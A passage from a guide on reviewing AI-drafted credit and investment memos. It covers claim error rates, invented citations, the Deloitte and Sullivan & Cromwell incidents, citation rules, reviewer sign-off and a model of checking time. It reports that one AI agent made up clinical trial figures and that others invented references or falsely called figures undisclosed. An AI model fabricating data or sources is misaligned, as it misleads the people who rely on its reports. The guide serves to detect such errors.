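Any threshold gives people a reason to stay below it. If the full tier starts at $10 million, a manager in a hurry could present the $20 million loan as three smaller loans, each with its own memo. An analyst could also avoid the controls by labeling a credit memo "background notes".

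Firms have the same problem with purchasing limits, and a similar remedy works here. The bank can add up everything it lends to the same borrower over, say, twelve months and apply the tier to the total. A document's title should not affect which controls apply. If the committee reads the "background notes" before it votes, the notes need the full controls.

Someone outside the lending team can also read a sample of light-tier documents each quarter and look for amounts that bunch just under the limit. Bunching is a reason to check those loans for evasion, but not proof of it, since borrowers may have their own reasons for asking for $9.5 million.

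### How often AI-drafted memos contain an error

Whether every full-tier memo needs checking depends on how often such memos are wrong. Luo and colleagues assembled official documents on 30 public companies for each of the 12 quarters from 2023 through 2025, making 360 cases. Four AI agents each wrote a memo of 900 to 1,200 words on every case, using only that case's documents. Software then split the 1,440 memos into 77,272 claims and compared them with the same documents. It labelled a claim as refuted only when evidence on the same company, period and measure directly contradicted it.

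Between 1.17% and 1.77% of the claims contradicted the filings, depending on the agent, but 37% to 41% of the memos contained at least one such claim.

The gap arises because a memo contains many claims. Suppose each claim has a probability p of being wrong, independently of the others. The chance that all n claims are right is (1 − p)^n, so the chance that at least one is wrong is 1 − (1 − p)^n. For a memo with 50 claims and an error rate of 1%, this is 1 − 0.99^50, or 39.5%. To reduce it to 5%, the error rate would have to fall to about one claim in 1,000.

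The table compares the formula's predictions with what the researchers observed.

| Agent | Claims per memo | Claims that contradict filings | Memos with at least one, predicted | Memos with at least one, observed | Contradictions per affected memo |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Codex (GPT-5.5) | 63.2 | 1.77% | 68% | 37% | 3.02 |
| Claude (Sonnet 4.6) | 49.8 | 1.28% | 47% | 41% | 1.57 |
| DeepSeek (V4-Pro) | 48.4 | 1.17% | 43% | 40% | 1.41 |
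| Qwen (qwen3.8-flash) | 53.3 | 1.19% | 47% | 41% | 1.54 |

Luo and colleagues offer the formula only as an illustration, because they suspect that errors cluster. The comparison suggests they are right, especially for Codex. Its 402 contradicted claims were in 133 of its 360 memos, and 25 memos had six or more. About a third of the 402 were false statements that a company had not disclosed something. An agent that fails to find a figure may call it undisclosed more than once in the same memo. For example, Codex wrote in three sections of the Home Depot memo that comparable sales growth was undisclosed. The filings contradicted 7 of that memo's 47 claims.

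Because errors cluster, one error in an AI-drafted memo is a good reason to suspect more, so the reviewer should check the remaining claims instead of fixing that one and signing. Clustering also complicates the choice of tool, because Codex produced the smallest share of affected memos, but those memos were the worst.

An investment practitioner read some of the memos closely and identified four patterns of error, which can overlap:

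- Time: the memo presents something from outside the reporting period, often a later event, as established fact.
- Unit: the figure exists in the source, but the memo gets its size or sign wrong, for example by turning a fall into a rise.
- Context: the agent uses the right document but the wrong place in it, for example by repeating a nearby description instead of the figure itself.
- Concept: the memo treats two different measures as the same. The 3.1 ratio in the loan memo is an error of this kind.

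The practitioner did not count how often each pattern occurred or review Qwen's memos. Timing errors may be more common than the headline rates suggest. If the bundle doesn't mention a later event, nothing in it contradicts the claim, so the software tends to label the claim unverified instead of refuted.

### What the error rates leave out

Not every contradiction is material. The covenant ratio could decide the loan, but few investors would change their minds over the figure for sales per square foot in the Home Depot memo, which the software marked as refuted in two places.

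Average error rates also don't show how large the errors are. In *Flaws in the LLM Automation Narrative*, Perrett, Elliott and colleagues (2026) had OpenAI's Codex 5.2 write a script for the same statistical task 20 times. Three scripts failed to run. Eight performed about as well as middle-ranking entries in a 2016 competition between human experts, while two gave estimates that were wrong by more than 100 billion standard deviations. Anyone who looked at those two results would have known they were wrong. The difference between 3.1 and 3.9 is more dangerous in a loan memo because it looks minor and is easier to miss.

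The number of errors that the software missed is unknown. Luo and colleagues had people review 200 of the refuted claims, and the reviewers agreed with the software on 188. The researchers also describe an audit of claims that the software labelled verified, but their paper has unfilled placeholders where the results should be. A further 5% to 11% of claims were unverified, and 27% to 42% were only partly verified, including the annual sales figures in Home Depot's quarterly memo. The true share of memos with an error is therefore probably above 37% to 41%, even allowing for the few claims that the software wrongly marked as refuted.

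Newer models than the four tested may make fewer mistakes. But the test used official documents from large public companies. A private borrower's accounts may be less orderly, and a memo on that borrower may depend on contracts that no standard data source covers.

### How investment bankers rated AI's work

The benchmark *BankerToolBench* (Lau, Dücker and colleagues, April 2026) tested AI agents on longer and more varied work. It set them 100 tasks of the kind that junior investment bankers do, such as building a merger model in a spreadsheet or preparing slides for a client. The tasks took human bankers five hours on average.

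The title of The Decoder's *500 investment bankers review AI outputs and find none ready* is misleading about who judged the results. The project involved 502 bankers, but most of them answered surveys or helped to build the tasks. Only 21 rated whether the outputs were ready, giving 172 ratings of work by GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6.

The bankers did not rate any of this work as ready to send to a boss. According to The Decoder, they judged that it needed light edits in 13% of ratings, moderate edits in 19% and major rework in 41%, and that it was unusable in 27%. Even so, in 69% of cases the banker would rather have worked from the AI's version than started again. The bankers often disagreed with one another, particularly about the better work.

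Some faults would be hard to spot without checking one part of the work against another. One presentation listed a company's revenue as $189.5 billion on one slide and $201.0 billion on the next. In another task, the agent found no filings for a drug company and made up clinical trial figures.

These results look much worse than those for the investment memos, around 60% of which contained no contradiction that the software could find. But besides factual accuracy, the bankers were judging whether the spreadsheet had working formulas, whether the method suited the deal and whether the slides looked professional. A bank that wants to know how often its own AI drafts are wrong has to define "wrong" and test the kind of documents it produces.

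Lau and colleagues also separate serious errors from trivial ones. Experienced bankers wrote an average of 150 pass-or-fail criteria for each task and weighted each criterion 1 (nice to have), 3 (minor), 5 (major) or 10 (critical). GPT-5.4, the best model in the test, met every critical criterion in only 2% of tasks. A bank could weight the claims in a credit memo similarly, with 10 for the covenant ratio and 1 for the year the borrower was founded, so that the reviewer starts with the claims that matter most to the loan.

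AI agents have improved since April. Mercor's *Best AI models for investment banking analyst agents* reports that, as of September 2026, the leading agent, running on Gemini 3.7 Flash, completed 71.3% of the tasks in a different banking benchmark at the first attempt. The older Gemini 3.5 Flash completed 11.9%. Mercor sells evaluations of this kind. Its benchmark uses narrower tasks; in the sample task, the agent edits an existing merger model and must get eight figures exactly right.

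The two benchmarks' scores are therefore not comparable. Scores on BankerToolBench alone can also differ for reasons unrelated to the quality of the work, since the AI developer MiniMax used one of its own models as the grader when it ran the benchmark. An agent that completes 71.3% of tasks still fails nearly three in ten, so a bank would have little reason yet to move its merger models out of the full tier.

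## Requiring citations

A full-tier document needs a pinpoint citation for every claim that could change the decision. Analysts will interpret this rule differently unless the firm tells them what counts as a source, how to support a figure that appears in no document, and who will check the citations. Checking is easy to neglect. In the two reader experiments discussed below, most people who were given sources never looked at one.

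### A rule that analysts can follow

A firm could put the following wording into its lending or investment policy:

1. Give a source for every claim that would change the recommendation, the amount, the price or the terms if it were wrong. If a sentence makes several such claims, give a source for each.
2. Cite the exact page, table cell, clause or paragraph, in a copy saved to the deal file. Record the document's date and the date you saved it.
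3. Use the best available source for that kind of claim. Never cite an AI summary.
4. For a calculated figure, show the formula and cite a source for each input.
5. For a claim that a company did not disclose something, list the documents you searched, the words you searched for and the sections you read. Write "not found in these documents" instead of "not disclosed".
6. Label judgements and forecasts, name the person who holds them, and cite the facts behind them.

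Splitting sentences into claims takes some practice. The loan memo states that net debt will be $62 million, or 3.1 times earnings, which is within the covenant limit of 3.5. That sentence depends on at least four claims: the net debt, the earnings, the limit, and the assumption that the memo calculates its ratio as the covenant requires. One footnote at the end would look complete even if it didn't support all of them. The assumption is wrong, and it is the easiest claim to leave without a source because it contains no number.

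To show that nobody has changed a saved copy, software can record a hash, a short string calculated from the file's contents. If someone later alters a single digit, the recalculated hash will be different. Some data providers' licences restrict copying. In those cases, the analyst can record the query, when it ran and the value it returned.

The best source depends on the claim:

| Claim | Best source | Acceptable if nothing better exists | Not enough alone |
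|---|---|---|---|
| Past results | Audited accounts | Unaudited accounts, labelled as such | Management presentation |
| Contract term | Signed contract with its amendments | Latest draft, if nobody has signed yet | Summary of the deal |
| Market price | Exchange or data provider, with date and time | Dealer's quote | News article |
| Management's plans | Dated statement by management | News article that quotes it | Another analyst's paraphrase |

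Showing the formula lets readers see the choices behind the final number. If the company already has net debt of $42 million and plans to spend the whole $20 million loan, the memo would show 42 + 20 = 62. A reader could then ask whether the company will spend the whole loan, because any cash it keeps would reduce net debt.

Claims that something is missing need different evidence, because no single page can prove them. The analyst should record the search in the file, including the terms used, so that a checker can repeat it and try terms the analyst forgot. Such a claim can be wrong, as in the Home Depot memo, which called comparable sales growth "not disclosed" when the earnings release gave it. Companies may call this measure "same-store" or "like-for-like" sales, so a search for one phrase can miss the others. Text searches also skip scanned pages that the software has not converted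 into text.

The label for judgements lets analysts be honest when they have no source to cite. For example, there is no page to cite for "Management will probably keep costs under control." If every sentence needed a source, an analyst might cite last year's annual report, which would make an opinion look like a finding.

### Checking a citation in four steps

It makes sense to check first that the cited document exists, since this takes the least effort and comparing definitions depends on it. The table applies the checks to the loan memo's claim that earnings are $20 million, for which the AI system cites a page of the management presentation.

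| Question | What software can do | What a person has to do | Result for the loan memo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the source exist? | Open the file or link, or look up the title in a catalogue | Deal with paywalls and paper documents | Pass |
| Is it the right version? | Compare hashes and flag newer files | Decide which version is in force | Pass |
| Does the passage support the claim? | Search the page for the number or quotation | Read the passage with its headings and footnotes | Pass for adjusted earnings, fail for covenant earnings |
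| Do the period, unit, scope and accounting basis match? | Compare labels where the figures carry them | Compare the definitions | Fail, because the covenant uses reported earnings |

Software can do nearly all the existence check. It can also detect whether a saved file has changed, but it can't always determine whether the right file was saved. If the parties to the loan exchange five drafts of the agreement, a citation to the third may be exact and the file intact, even though the lawyers changed the definition of earnings in the fourth. Companies also restate earlier accounts, so two official documents can give different profits for the same year.

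For the support check, software can quickly confirm that "$20 million" appears on the cited page. But nearby words such as "up to", "before" or "excluding" can change what the number means, so a person should read the column heading and any footnote as well as the figure. An AI model can also attempt this check, but it has its own weaknesses.

The last check covers the labels on a figure, which include its period, unit, scope and accounting basis. Scope is the part of the business the figure covers, such as the whole group or one subsidiary. Accounting basis is the set of rules or adjustments behind the figure. Listed US companies file accounts with machine-readable tags for much of this information, so software can compare many of the labels. A private borrower's presentation usually has no such tags, so someone has to read it.

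The firm can make the loan memo's error harder to miss by requiring the analyst to cite the clause that defines each input to every covenant ratio. The analyst would then have to fill in "earnings as defined in the agreement" before finishing the memo, and would probably find the $16 million without a checker's help.

A person needs to check only the claims that could change the decision. If 20 of a memo's 50 claims could do so, and each takes two minutes to check, the work takes 40 minutes instead of 100.

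When a citation fails, the claim it supported may be false. The analyst should find out how the claim got into the draft and check the other claims that came from the same place, rather than simply looking for another document that fits the sentence.

### How often AI systems invent sources

An AI system can cite a document it has opened, or it can compose a reference from memory, as it does other text. References composed from memory are unreliable. Naser (2026), in *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters*, asked ten models without web search for academic references and found no matching publication for between 11.4% and 56.8% of them, depending on the model. These rates are slightly too high, because a second model with web search found 8 of 75 sampled works that had been counted as invented.

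Every model did worse when Naser asked for recent work instead of older classics. When he gave the models the same topics without requesting references, none of their 3,030 answers included any, so the request for citations prompted the invented ones. An analyst who finishes a memo and then asks a chatbot to "add sources" may be adding invented citations to a memo that had none.

Web search reduces the problem but does not eliminate it. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch, 2026) examined the web addresses that ten AI systems cited when answering research questions, including some on finance. All ten had web search or were "deep research" agents, which run many searches and write a long report. Depending on the system, 3% to 13% of the addresses had probably never existed, because they failed to load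 and the Wayback Machine, an archive of old web pages, held no copy. Including pages that had once existed but had since disappeared, 5% to 18% of addresses failed to load.

Of the two deep research agents tested, Google's invented 13.3% of the web addresses it cited and OpenAI's invented 3.5%, so a buyer cannot assume that an agent that searches more will cite more reliably. In a separate set of questions from experts in 32 fields, business had the lowest share of failed addresses, at 5.4%. Today's leading models are newer than these systems and may do better.

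Rao and colleagues also wrote a short program that tests each web address, and let three models use it to correct their own answers. The share of addresses that failed had ranged from 4.9% to 16.0%, and it fell to under 1%. A smaller model, GPT-5-nano, ran the test but kept proposing addresses that the program had flagged, and 7.5% of its addresses still failed. The program could not classify roughly 10% to 20% of the three larger models' addresses, often because the site blocked automated visitors or charged for access.

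A bank should automate the check that each cited page exists, because it costs little. But a working link to the wrong quarter's results would still pass.

A stricter option is to let the AI system cite only documents in the deal file and have software reject any other citation. That should stop invented sources from reaching the memo, though the system can still misread real ones. The four agents that wrote the 1,440 investment memos worked only from folders of official documents, and over a third of the memos still contradicted those documents.

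Ordinary reviewing does not reliably catch invented references either. *LLM hallucinations in the wild* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) examined 111 million references in 2.5 million scientific papers. Some references go unmatched for innocent reasons, such as a misspelt title, so the researchers measured how much the unmatched share had risen since before language models were widely used. By August 2025 the increase had reached 1.91% of references on SSRN, a site for working papers in the social sciences, law and the humanities.

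Zhao and colleagues then followed 2,241 biology papers with unmatched references from first public draft to journal publication. An estimated 85.3% of the invented references survived editing and peer review. A survey in Xu, Qiu and colleagues' *GHOSTCITE* (2026) may explain this, as 76.7% of the reviewers who responded did not check references thoroughly. Peer reviewers mostly judge the research, as credit reviewers mostly judge the loan. Unless a firm makes checking that references exist a separate task, everyone may assume somebody else has done it.

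Checking citations can be laborious. In Xu and colleagues' audit, software flagged 2,530 of 2.2 million references in computer science papers as suspicious. Sixteen people took about a month to check those by hand and confirmed 739 as invalid, so about seven in ten flags were false alarms. A bank should find this easier, because software can compare a memo's citations with a short list of files instead of the world's academic literature.

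### How citations affect readers

A citation can change how much a reader trusts a claim, even if it has nothing to do with the claim. For *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025) recruited 303 people through an online research panel. Each participant asked ChatGPT ten of their own questions and rated their trust in each short answer from 1 to 10. The researchers randomly assigned participants to see no citations, one or five. Some saw links to relevant web pages, while others saw random links from earlier participants' questions.

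Ding and colleagues report that people trusted answers with citations more than answers without them. Even random citations raised trust, though relevant ones raised it more. Five citations raised trust no more than one did.

Participants could check a citation by hovering over its number to see the web address. They did so for only 193 of the 1,976 answers with citations, or 9.8%. Trust was lower for the answers they checked, but checking may not have caused this, because people who already doubted an answer had more reason to look. When people checked random citations, their average trust was 7.55, compared with 7.73 for answers without citations, a difference small enough to be due to chance. A random citation may therefore stop raising trust once someone checks it, although this comparison rests on few answers.

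The study measured trust, not accuracy, so it does not show whether citations helped anyone find a mistake. Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) tested this directly in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*. They gave 308 US adults eight factual questions, each with an answer from a fictional AI system called Theta. Participants did not know that half of the answers were wrong. Each answer came with an explanation, three clickable sources, both or neither, and each participant saw every combination once with a right answer and once with a wrong one.

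| What participants saw | Participants correct when the AI was right | Participants correct when the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 67.2% | 21.8% |
| Answer with sources | 73.4% | 31.8% |
| Answer with explanation | 78.2% | 17.2% |
| Answer with explanation and sources | 79.9% | 23.1% |

When the AI was wrong, adding sources to the bare answer raised people's accuracy by 10 percentage points, while adding an explanation lowered it by almost 5. With both, people did barely better than with the bare answer. A credit memo is closest to this combined case, since it argues for a conclusion and cites sources. Fluent reasoning may therefore cancel much of the benefit of citations.

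Sources also made people more confident in their final answers, even when the AI was wrong. On a scale of 1 to 7, average confidence rose from 4.92 with the answer alone to 5.43 with sources, although about two-thirds of the people who saw those sources still got the question wrong.

Most participants, 189 of the 308, never opened a source. When the AI was wrong, people who opened one were right 37.0% of the time, compared with 24.2% for those who did not. Part of that gap may exist because more careful participants were more likely to click. Even the people who opened a source were wrong 63% of the time in these cases, although the sources were real and relevant, and the researchers found them generally accurate.

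Some of Theta's explanations contradicted themselves. One put more than two-thirds of South Americans in Brazil, but gave populations of about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent. When a wrong answer came with a contradictory explanation, participants were right 30.3% of the time, compared with 16.7% when the explanation was consistent. The evidence is limited, because only three of the twelve explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves and the researchers had not planned this. But it is a reason to show the inputs to a calculation, since readers can notice a contradiction like this only if they see both numbers.

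These percentages don't predict how well a credit reviewer would do. Kim and colleagues chose questions that most people had got wrong in a trial, using facts from children's books. The participants had no training in the subjects, no duty to check and little to lose. Credit reviewers know their subject and may have to answer for a bad loan, though they also work under time pressure and may trust the colleague who prepared the memo. The finding most likely to apply to them is that many people leave sources unopened when checking is optional. A firm that wants sources opened should assign the task and ask for a record of the result.

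### Deloitte's report for the Australian government

In 2025 the consulting firm Deloitte reviewed the Targeted Compliance Framework, the system Australia uses to penalise welfare recipients who miss their obligations. The government paid A$440,000 for the review. The report contained the kind of mistake that a citation rule should catch, although it was not a credit or investment document.

*Deloitte to refund government, admits using AI in $440k report* (Tadros and Karp, 2025) described three references to academic works that did not exist and a made-up quotation from a Federal Court judgment in Deloitte's report. The corrected version of the report removed more than a dozen non-existent references and footnotes. The Department of Employment and Workplace Relations, which commissioned the report, called the changes "a small number of corrections" on its page for the *Targeted Compliance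 Framework Assurance Review Final Report* (2025).

BusinessNow's *Deloitte caught using hallucinating AI in report for Australian government* credits an outside academic, Chris Rudge, with finding the errors by cross-checking the citations. The *Australian Financial Review* put questions to Deloitte on 22 August, seven weeks after the date on the report.

In a letter of 2 September that Australia's Department of Finance later released, Deloitte explained how the errors occurred. At the end of the project, its team gave AI tools a list of sources and a set of draft citations, and asked them to complete the citations in the correct style. The team also used AI to shorten a summary of a court case. Asking a model to complete a citation can lead it to fill gaps with plausible details. The existence check therefore has to come after the last AI edit, however minor that edit seems.

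Deloitte wrote in the same letter that its staff had reviewed the AI output before using it, correcting some errors but missing others. Six weeks later, in an apology to the department, Deloitte (2025) accepted that "appropriate review and oversight processes were not followed". It is unclear from the two statements what the reviewers did, but a record of who had looked up each reference would have made this clear.

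Deloitte repaid A$97,587, about 22% of the fee. Finance officials gave that figure at a Senate hearing and admitted they had learned of the errors from the media, according to a statement from the Greens (2025), whose senators questioned them.

An existence check would have caught the invented books and articles. The newspaper's first enquiry listed only four titles, which anyone could have looked up in a library catalogue within a few minutes. The quotation probably needed a support check, because the court case that the AI summarised was real and looking it up would not have revealed a problem. Somebody had to search the judgment for the quoted words, which software can do in seconds.

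Deloitte and the department both said the corrections did not affect the report's findings. That may be true, but if a firm can delete more than a dozen references without changing a conclusion, the conclusions either had other support or never had enough. Citations attached to individual claims would let readers check which.

### An addition error in Western Australia

A year later, Deloitte had a similar problem with a report much closer to a financial decision. Western Australia paid A$166,000 for a cost-benefit analysis of merging three universities. Deloitte disclosed in the report that it had used generative AI to help gather research, summarise information and proofread. Times Higher Education's *Revise and resubmit* (2026) reports that "internet sleuths" found the errors that led the government to demand changes.

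Stanciuc (2026), in *WA seeks Deloitte refund over flawed AI-aided report*, reports that after the invented references came to light, journalists at Guardian Australia checked the sums in the appendix and found another error. Two costs of one possible merger added up to A$659 million, but the report gave the total as A$399 million, A$260 million too low. It is not clear whether a person or an AI system made that mistake.

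Looking up the references would not have exposed the wrong total, even if every source had been genuine. Finding the error required adding the two costs again. If a rule requires the formula and its inputs, software can easily recalculate each result before anyone reads the document.

Deloitte agreed to correct the report, and the government said it had been told the errors did not change the modelling or findings. The state had already asked Deloitte to speed up a refund. By late November, it had also suspended the firm from its state government work, according to Cedar News' *Debacle Reported by Deloitte suspended by WA government after AI* (2026).

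### Why citations cannot reveal omissions

A citation check starts from the claims in a memo, so it cannot lead to a fact that the memo leaves out. Suppose a note in the borrower's accounts discloses that its largest customer, which provides 30% of revenue, plans to leave next year. The AI system does not mention it. A checker could confirm all 50 claims and approve the memo without opening the page with the most important fact about the loan.

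A firm can turn some omissions into checkable claims by listing questions that every credit memo must answer, such as whether any customer provides more than 10% of revenue, how the agreement defines each covenant measure, and whether anything important has happened since the end of the financial year. Each answer needs a pinpoint citation or a record of the search. If the AI system misses that an important customer is leaving, the memo must state that the search found no sign of this, and a checker can test that statement by repeating the search.

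The list covers only the risks its writers thought of. For a large loan, the bank can also ask someone to read the notes to the accounts and the main contracts, write down the most important facts, and check whether the draft memo includes them. That person should read the sources before the draft, because the draft may influence which facts they consider important.

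## Reviewer sign-off

Someone can confirm every citation in a credit memo without asking whether the analyst used the right documents or whether the recommendation makes sense. Sign-off gives a named person the job of checking both. The firm has to decide who may sign, what they must do first, what the signature means and when it lapses.

### Who can review

The reviewer of a full-tier document needs knowledge of the subject, independence from the drafter, authority to refuse and enough time. Job titles say little about any of these, so it is better to ask about the particular person and document:

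- Competence: has this person worked on the same kind of decision? For the loan memo, that means someone who has negotiated or monitored loan covenants.
- Independence: did they choose the sources, write the AI system's instructions or edit the draft? Does their bonus depend on the loan?
- Authority: can they stop the memo from reaching the committee? If they refuse to sign, the refusal should stay in the file, so that the analyst can't quietly find a more agreeable reviewer.
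- Time: have they set aside hours for the review before the committee's deadline?

A reviewer who is strong on one of these can't make up for lacking another. The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which oversees the auditors of US-listed companies, applies this principle to competence and objectivity. Under *AS 2201*, its standard for auditing a listed company's controls over financial reporting, an auditor should not use the work of people with low objectivity, however competent, or low competence, however objective. By the same reasoning, the bank's best analyst should not sign off their own memo, and an independent colleague who has never read a loan agreement should not sign it off either.

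COSO's *Achieving Effective Internal Control Over Generative AI* (2026) adds that the people who configure an AI system should not also approve its output. COSO is a body sponsored by five accounting and auditing associations, and its guidance is voluntary. In one of the paper's examples, an AI system assigned audit papers to reviewers by expertise, and a wrong label sent an important project to a junior employee. A person should therefore confirm the choice of reviewer for full-tier documents.

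Time to review is the easiest requirement to neglect. Law360's *2 Attys Fined For AI Citation Errors But Local Counsel Spared* describes a Delaware case in which a judge found that three lawyers had broken conduct rules over a brief citing AI-invented authorities. One, the local counsel, said he had received the brief at the last minute, but he took responsibility for its errors. The judge imposed $3,000 sanctions on only the other two. A credit reviewer who receives a memo an hour before the committee meets needs the right to postpone the decision.

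### What the reviewer does before signing

For the loan memo, the review could run as follows:

1. Open the version that will go to the committee, and compare the documents the AI system received with those the decision requires. The missing loan agreement should come to light here.
2. Work out the decisive figures from the sources before reading the memo's figures. A reviewer who has already calculated 62 ÷ 16 = 3.9 will question a ratio of 3.1. A reviewer who sees 3.1 first may only check that it looks reasonable.
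3. Check the claims that could change the decision. If a colleague has already done the support checks, repeat some of them, including the riskiest.
4. Assume the facts are right and ask what could still make the recommendation wrong, such as the loss of a large customer.
5. Send errors back to the analyst, then check each correction and every passage that depends on it. Changing 3.1 to 3.9 also changes the sentence about the covenant, and probably the recommendation.
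6. Approve the memo for a stated use, approve it with conditions, or refuse.

The signature should come with a short statement of the work behind it. For example:

> I reviewed version 4 of this memo for the credit committee's meeting on 12 March. I recalculated net debt and the covenant ratio from the accounts and the signed loan agreement, and read the sources for the 20 claims marked as decisive. I did not check the industry forecast. I found one error, in the covenant ratio, and confirmed the correction.

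In the statement, the reviewer tells the committee what they checked and that they did not check the industry forecast, which is just as useful to know. The reviewer does not promise that the borrower will repay. The approval covers only one meeting, so a colleague who wants to send the memo to an outside investor needs a new sign-off.

### What reopens a sign-off

A signature applies to one version of a document and to the facts known at the time. Several events should reopen it:

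| Event | What the reviewer or firm should do |
|---|---|
| The borrower publishes new accounts | Update the affected figures, review the conclusions that rest on them, and sign again |
| Someone edits the signed memo, with or without AI | Compare it with the signed version, and review each change and anything that depends on it |
| An analyst generates the memo again with a new model or new instructions | Treat it as a new document and review all of it |
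| The model changes but the signed memo does not | Keep the sign-off, but test the new model before using it for another memo |

Even a correction needs a fresh review. *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case* (Brinsa, 2026) describes a dispute in Delaware's Court of Chancery in which the defendants complained that the plaintiffs' brief contained invented quotations and legal propositions. The plaintiffs' lawyer admitted revising the brief with an AI tool without verifying the citations, and filed a corrected version. The new version removed the quotation marks but kept the inaccurate descriptions of the cases. A reviewer who checked only that the false quotations were gone would have approved it.

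COSO recommends reassessing the risks of an AI system before a significant change affects the firm's work, including a change made by a vendor. In one of its illustrative cases, a legal team used AI to find termination clauses in supplier contracts. A vendor's update to the software that reads scanned text made the results worse. Quarterly monitoring flagged the problem, and the team reversed the update within 24 hours. But a problem that starts just after a quarterly check can go undetected for almost three months, so somebody still has to review the individual documents.

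### Why a signature is weak evidence

Auditors have long had to judge whether managers really review what they sign. In the alert *Considerations for Audits of Internal Control Over Financial Reporting* (2013), PCAOB staff warned auditors that verifying a sign-off "provides little or no evidence by itself" that the review is effective. The alert explains existing standards and creates no new rules. It followed inspections in which staff found that, in 46 of 309 audits, the audit firm lacked enough evidence for its opinion on the company's internal controls. Inspectors often criticised firms for not testing management reviews enough.

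AS 2201 ranks four ways of testing a control, from the weakest evidence to the strongest. Applied to the loan memo, they would be:

1. Inquiry: ask the reviewer whether they checked the covenant ratio.
2. Observation: watch them review a memo.
3. Inspection: read their notes and the pages they marked.
4. Re-performance: repeat their calculation from the same sources and compare the results.

Under the standard, inquiry alone is not enough to conclude that a control is effective, but it may be enough to update an earlier test when there is little risk that the control has stopped working. Observation can mislead because people may take more care when somebody is watching. Re-performing a calculation is possible only if the bank has kept the documents behind it.

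The 2013 alert also covers how precise a review is, meaning whether it could catch an error large enough to matter. A review tends to be more precise if its purpose is to find errors rather than explain differences, if it examines detailed figures instead of totals, and if the reviewer investigates small discrepancies. Suppose the credit reviewer knows that similar companies usually owe between 2.5 and 4 times their earnings. Both 3.1 and 3.9 fall within that range, so the reviewer could make the comparison carefully, record it honestly and still miss the breach. The review is precise enough only if the reviewer tests the definition of earnings.

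The alert adds that an auditor can't conclude that a control works merely because other audit tests found no errors. Similarly, a bank that has gone five years without an unpleasant covenant surprise may have careful reviewers, or it may just have healthy borrowers.

These PCAOB texts govern audits of financial reporting, so a bank isn't obliged to apply them to a loan memo. Its own auditors can still use the same tests to find out whether reviewers do the work. For that, the file should contain:

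- the first AI draft, the signed version and its hash
- saved copies of the sources
- the prompts, the AI system's outputs, and the model version and settings
- the reviewer's calculations and a list of the claims they checked
- each error they found, with its correction
- the reviewer's name, the date, the time spent, and any conditions or refusal

COSO wants such records to be detailed enough to trace what happened but proportionate to the risk, because excessive paperwork would use up the time AI saves. Software can store most of the items automatically, so the reviewer only has to write down the calculations, the claims checked and the errors.

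Under COSO's distinction, a manager who approves accounting entries using only an AI system's matches between the entries and their supporting documents is relying on the AI. COSO does not count it as reliance if the manager repeats the matching for all or some of the entries and keeps a record of doing so. By the same test, a credit reviewer who reads only the memo is relying on the AI, while one who recalculates the ratio from the loan agreement is not. When a firm relies on the AI, COSO expects stronger evidence about the system itself, including a record of the prompt, settings and model version.

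COSO's guidance comes closer than any of the regulators' texts to combining citations, sign-off and dissent. For AI output that supports judgement, such as forecasts and draft analyses, it recommends qualified reviewers and citations for all material outputs, and a record of disagreement between reviewers. One of its suggested measures is the percentage of decisions with reviewer sign-off, but a bank could score 100% on this even if its reviewers signed every memo unread. The percentage of outputs that needed correction during review, which COSO suggests for AI summaries, is more revealing. AI-drafted memos contradict their sources often enough that a bank should investigate if its reviewers almost never correct anything.

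### Sullivan & Cromwell's court filing

On 9 April 2026 the Wall Street law firm Sullivan & Cromwell filed an emergency motion in the US bankruptcy case of Prince Global Holdings, according to Canadian Lawyer's *Sullivan & Cromwell apologizes to US bankruptcy judge for AI‑generated errors*. The motion contained invented and incorrect citations and misquoted legal authorities, and the firm attributed some of the errors to AI hallucination. On 18 April a senior partner, Andrew Dietderich, wrote to the judge to apologise.

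The firm already prohibited using AI output without independently verifying it. Law360's *Sullivan & Cromwell Alerts SDNY To AI Errors In Ch. 15 Case* quotes the letter's account of this policy. Lawyers had to complete two training modules before they could use generative AI, and the firm tracked completion. The training taught them to "trust nothing and verify everything". Solicitor News (2026) reports that lawyers did not follow the policy on this motion, and that a secondary review also missed the errors.

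The training records could show that lawyers knew the rule, but not that anyone had looked up the citations in a particular motion. Law360's account mentions no record of such a check, and the news reports don't explain what the secondary reviewers examined. They may have concentrated on the legal argument and assumed that the drafters had checked the authorities. The motion was urgent, so they may also have been short of time, but both explanations are guesses. If the firm had refused to file without a complete list of the authorities, naming the person who had opened each one, it would have found the gap in time.

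Boies Schiller Flexner, a law firm on the opposing side, found the errors. Lawyers in a dispute have a strong reason to check the other side's citations, but they may be less thorough with their own side's work. Law360 reports that earlier in 2026, Boies Schiller lawyers failed to catch AI errors that a lawyer at another firm had introduced into a shared filing in a case against Amazon.

A credit memo, unlike a court filing, has no opposing lawyer to check it. The borrower is unlikely to see the memo, and has little reason to complain if it understates the borrower's debt ratio. The bank therefore has to give somebody on its own staff a reason to look for errors.

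*Sullivan & Cromwell Legal Snafu Shreds AI's Hype* (Mukunda, 2026) cites a database of similar incidents that grew from about 90 entries to 1,333 in a year. Many involved small firms or people representing themselves. Some of the growth may be because more people are looking for such errors, but the Sullivan & Cromwell case shows that a large firm with a written policy and a second review can make them too.

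### How long the reviewer should check

Even a good reviewer has to stop at some point. Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, adapts the mathematics of search to estimate when. The model uses four quantities:

- q is the share of drafts that contain an error that matters.
- κ (the Greek letter kappa) is the average number of minutes it takes to find an error that is there.
- R is the number of minutes it takes to repair an error once the reviewer finds it.
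- c is the cost of an error that escapes, measured in minutes of work to deal with it later.

In this model, a reviewer who checks for V minutes misses an error with probability e^(−V/κ). If κ is 20 minutes, the reviewer would miss 37% of errors after 20 minutes, 14% after 40 and 5% after an hour. The reviewer therefore finds more errors in the early minutes than in the later ones.

The expected total cost of a draft, in minutes, is the checking time plus the cost of repairs and escaped errors:

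V + qR + q(c − R)e^(−V/κ)

The reviewer should stop when another minute of checking is expected to save only one minute. Setting the derivative to zero gives a checking time of κ ln(q/q†), where q† = κ/(c − R). If the share of faulty drafts is at or below q†, any checking is expected to take more time than it saves, so the best checking time is zero.

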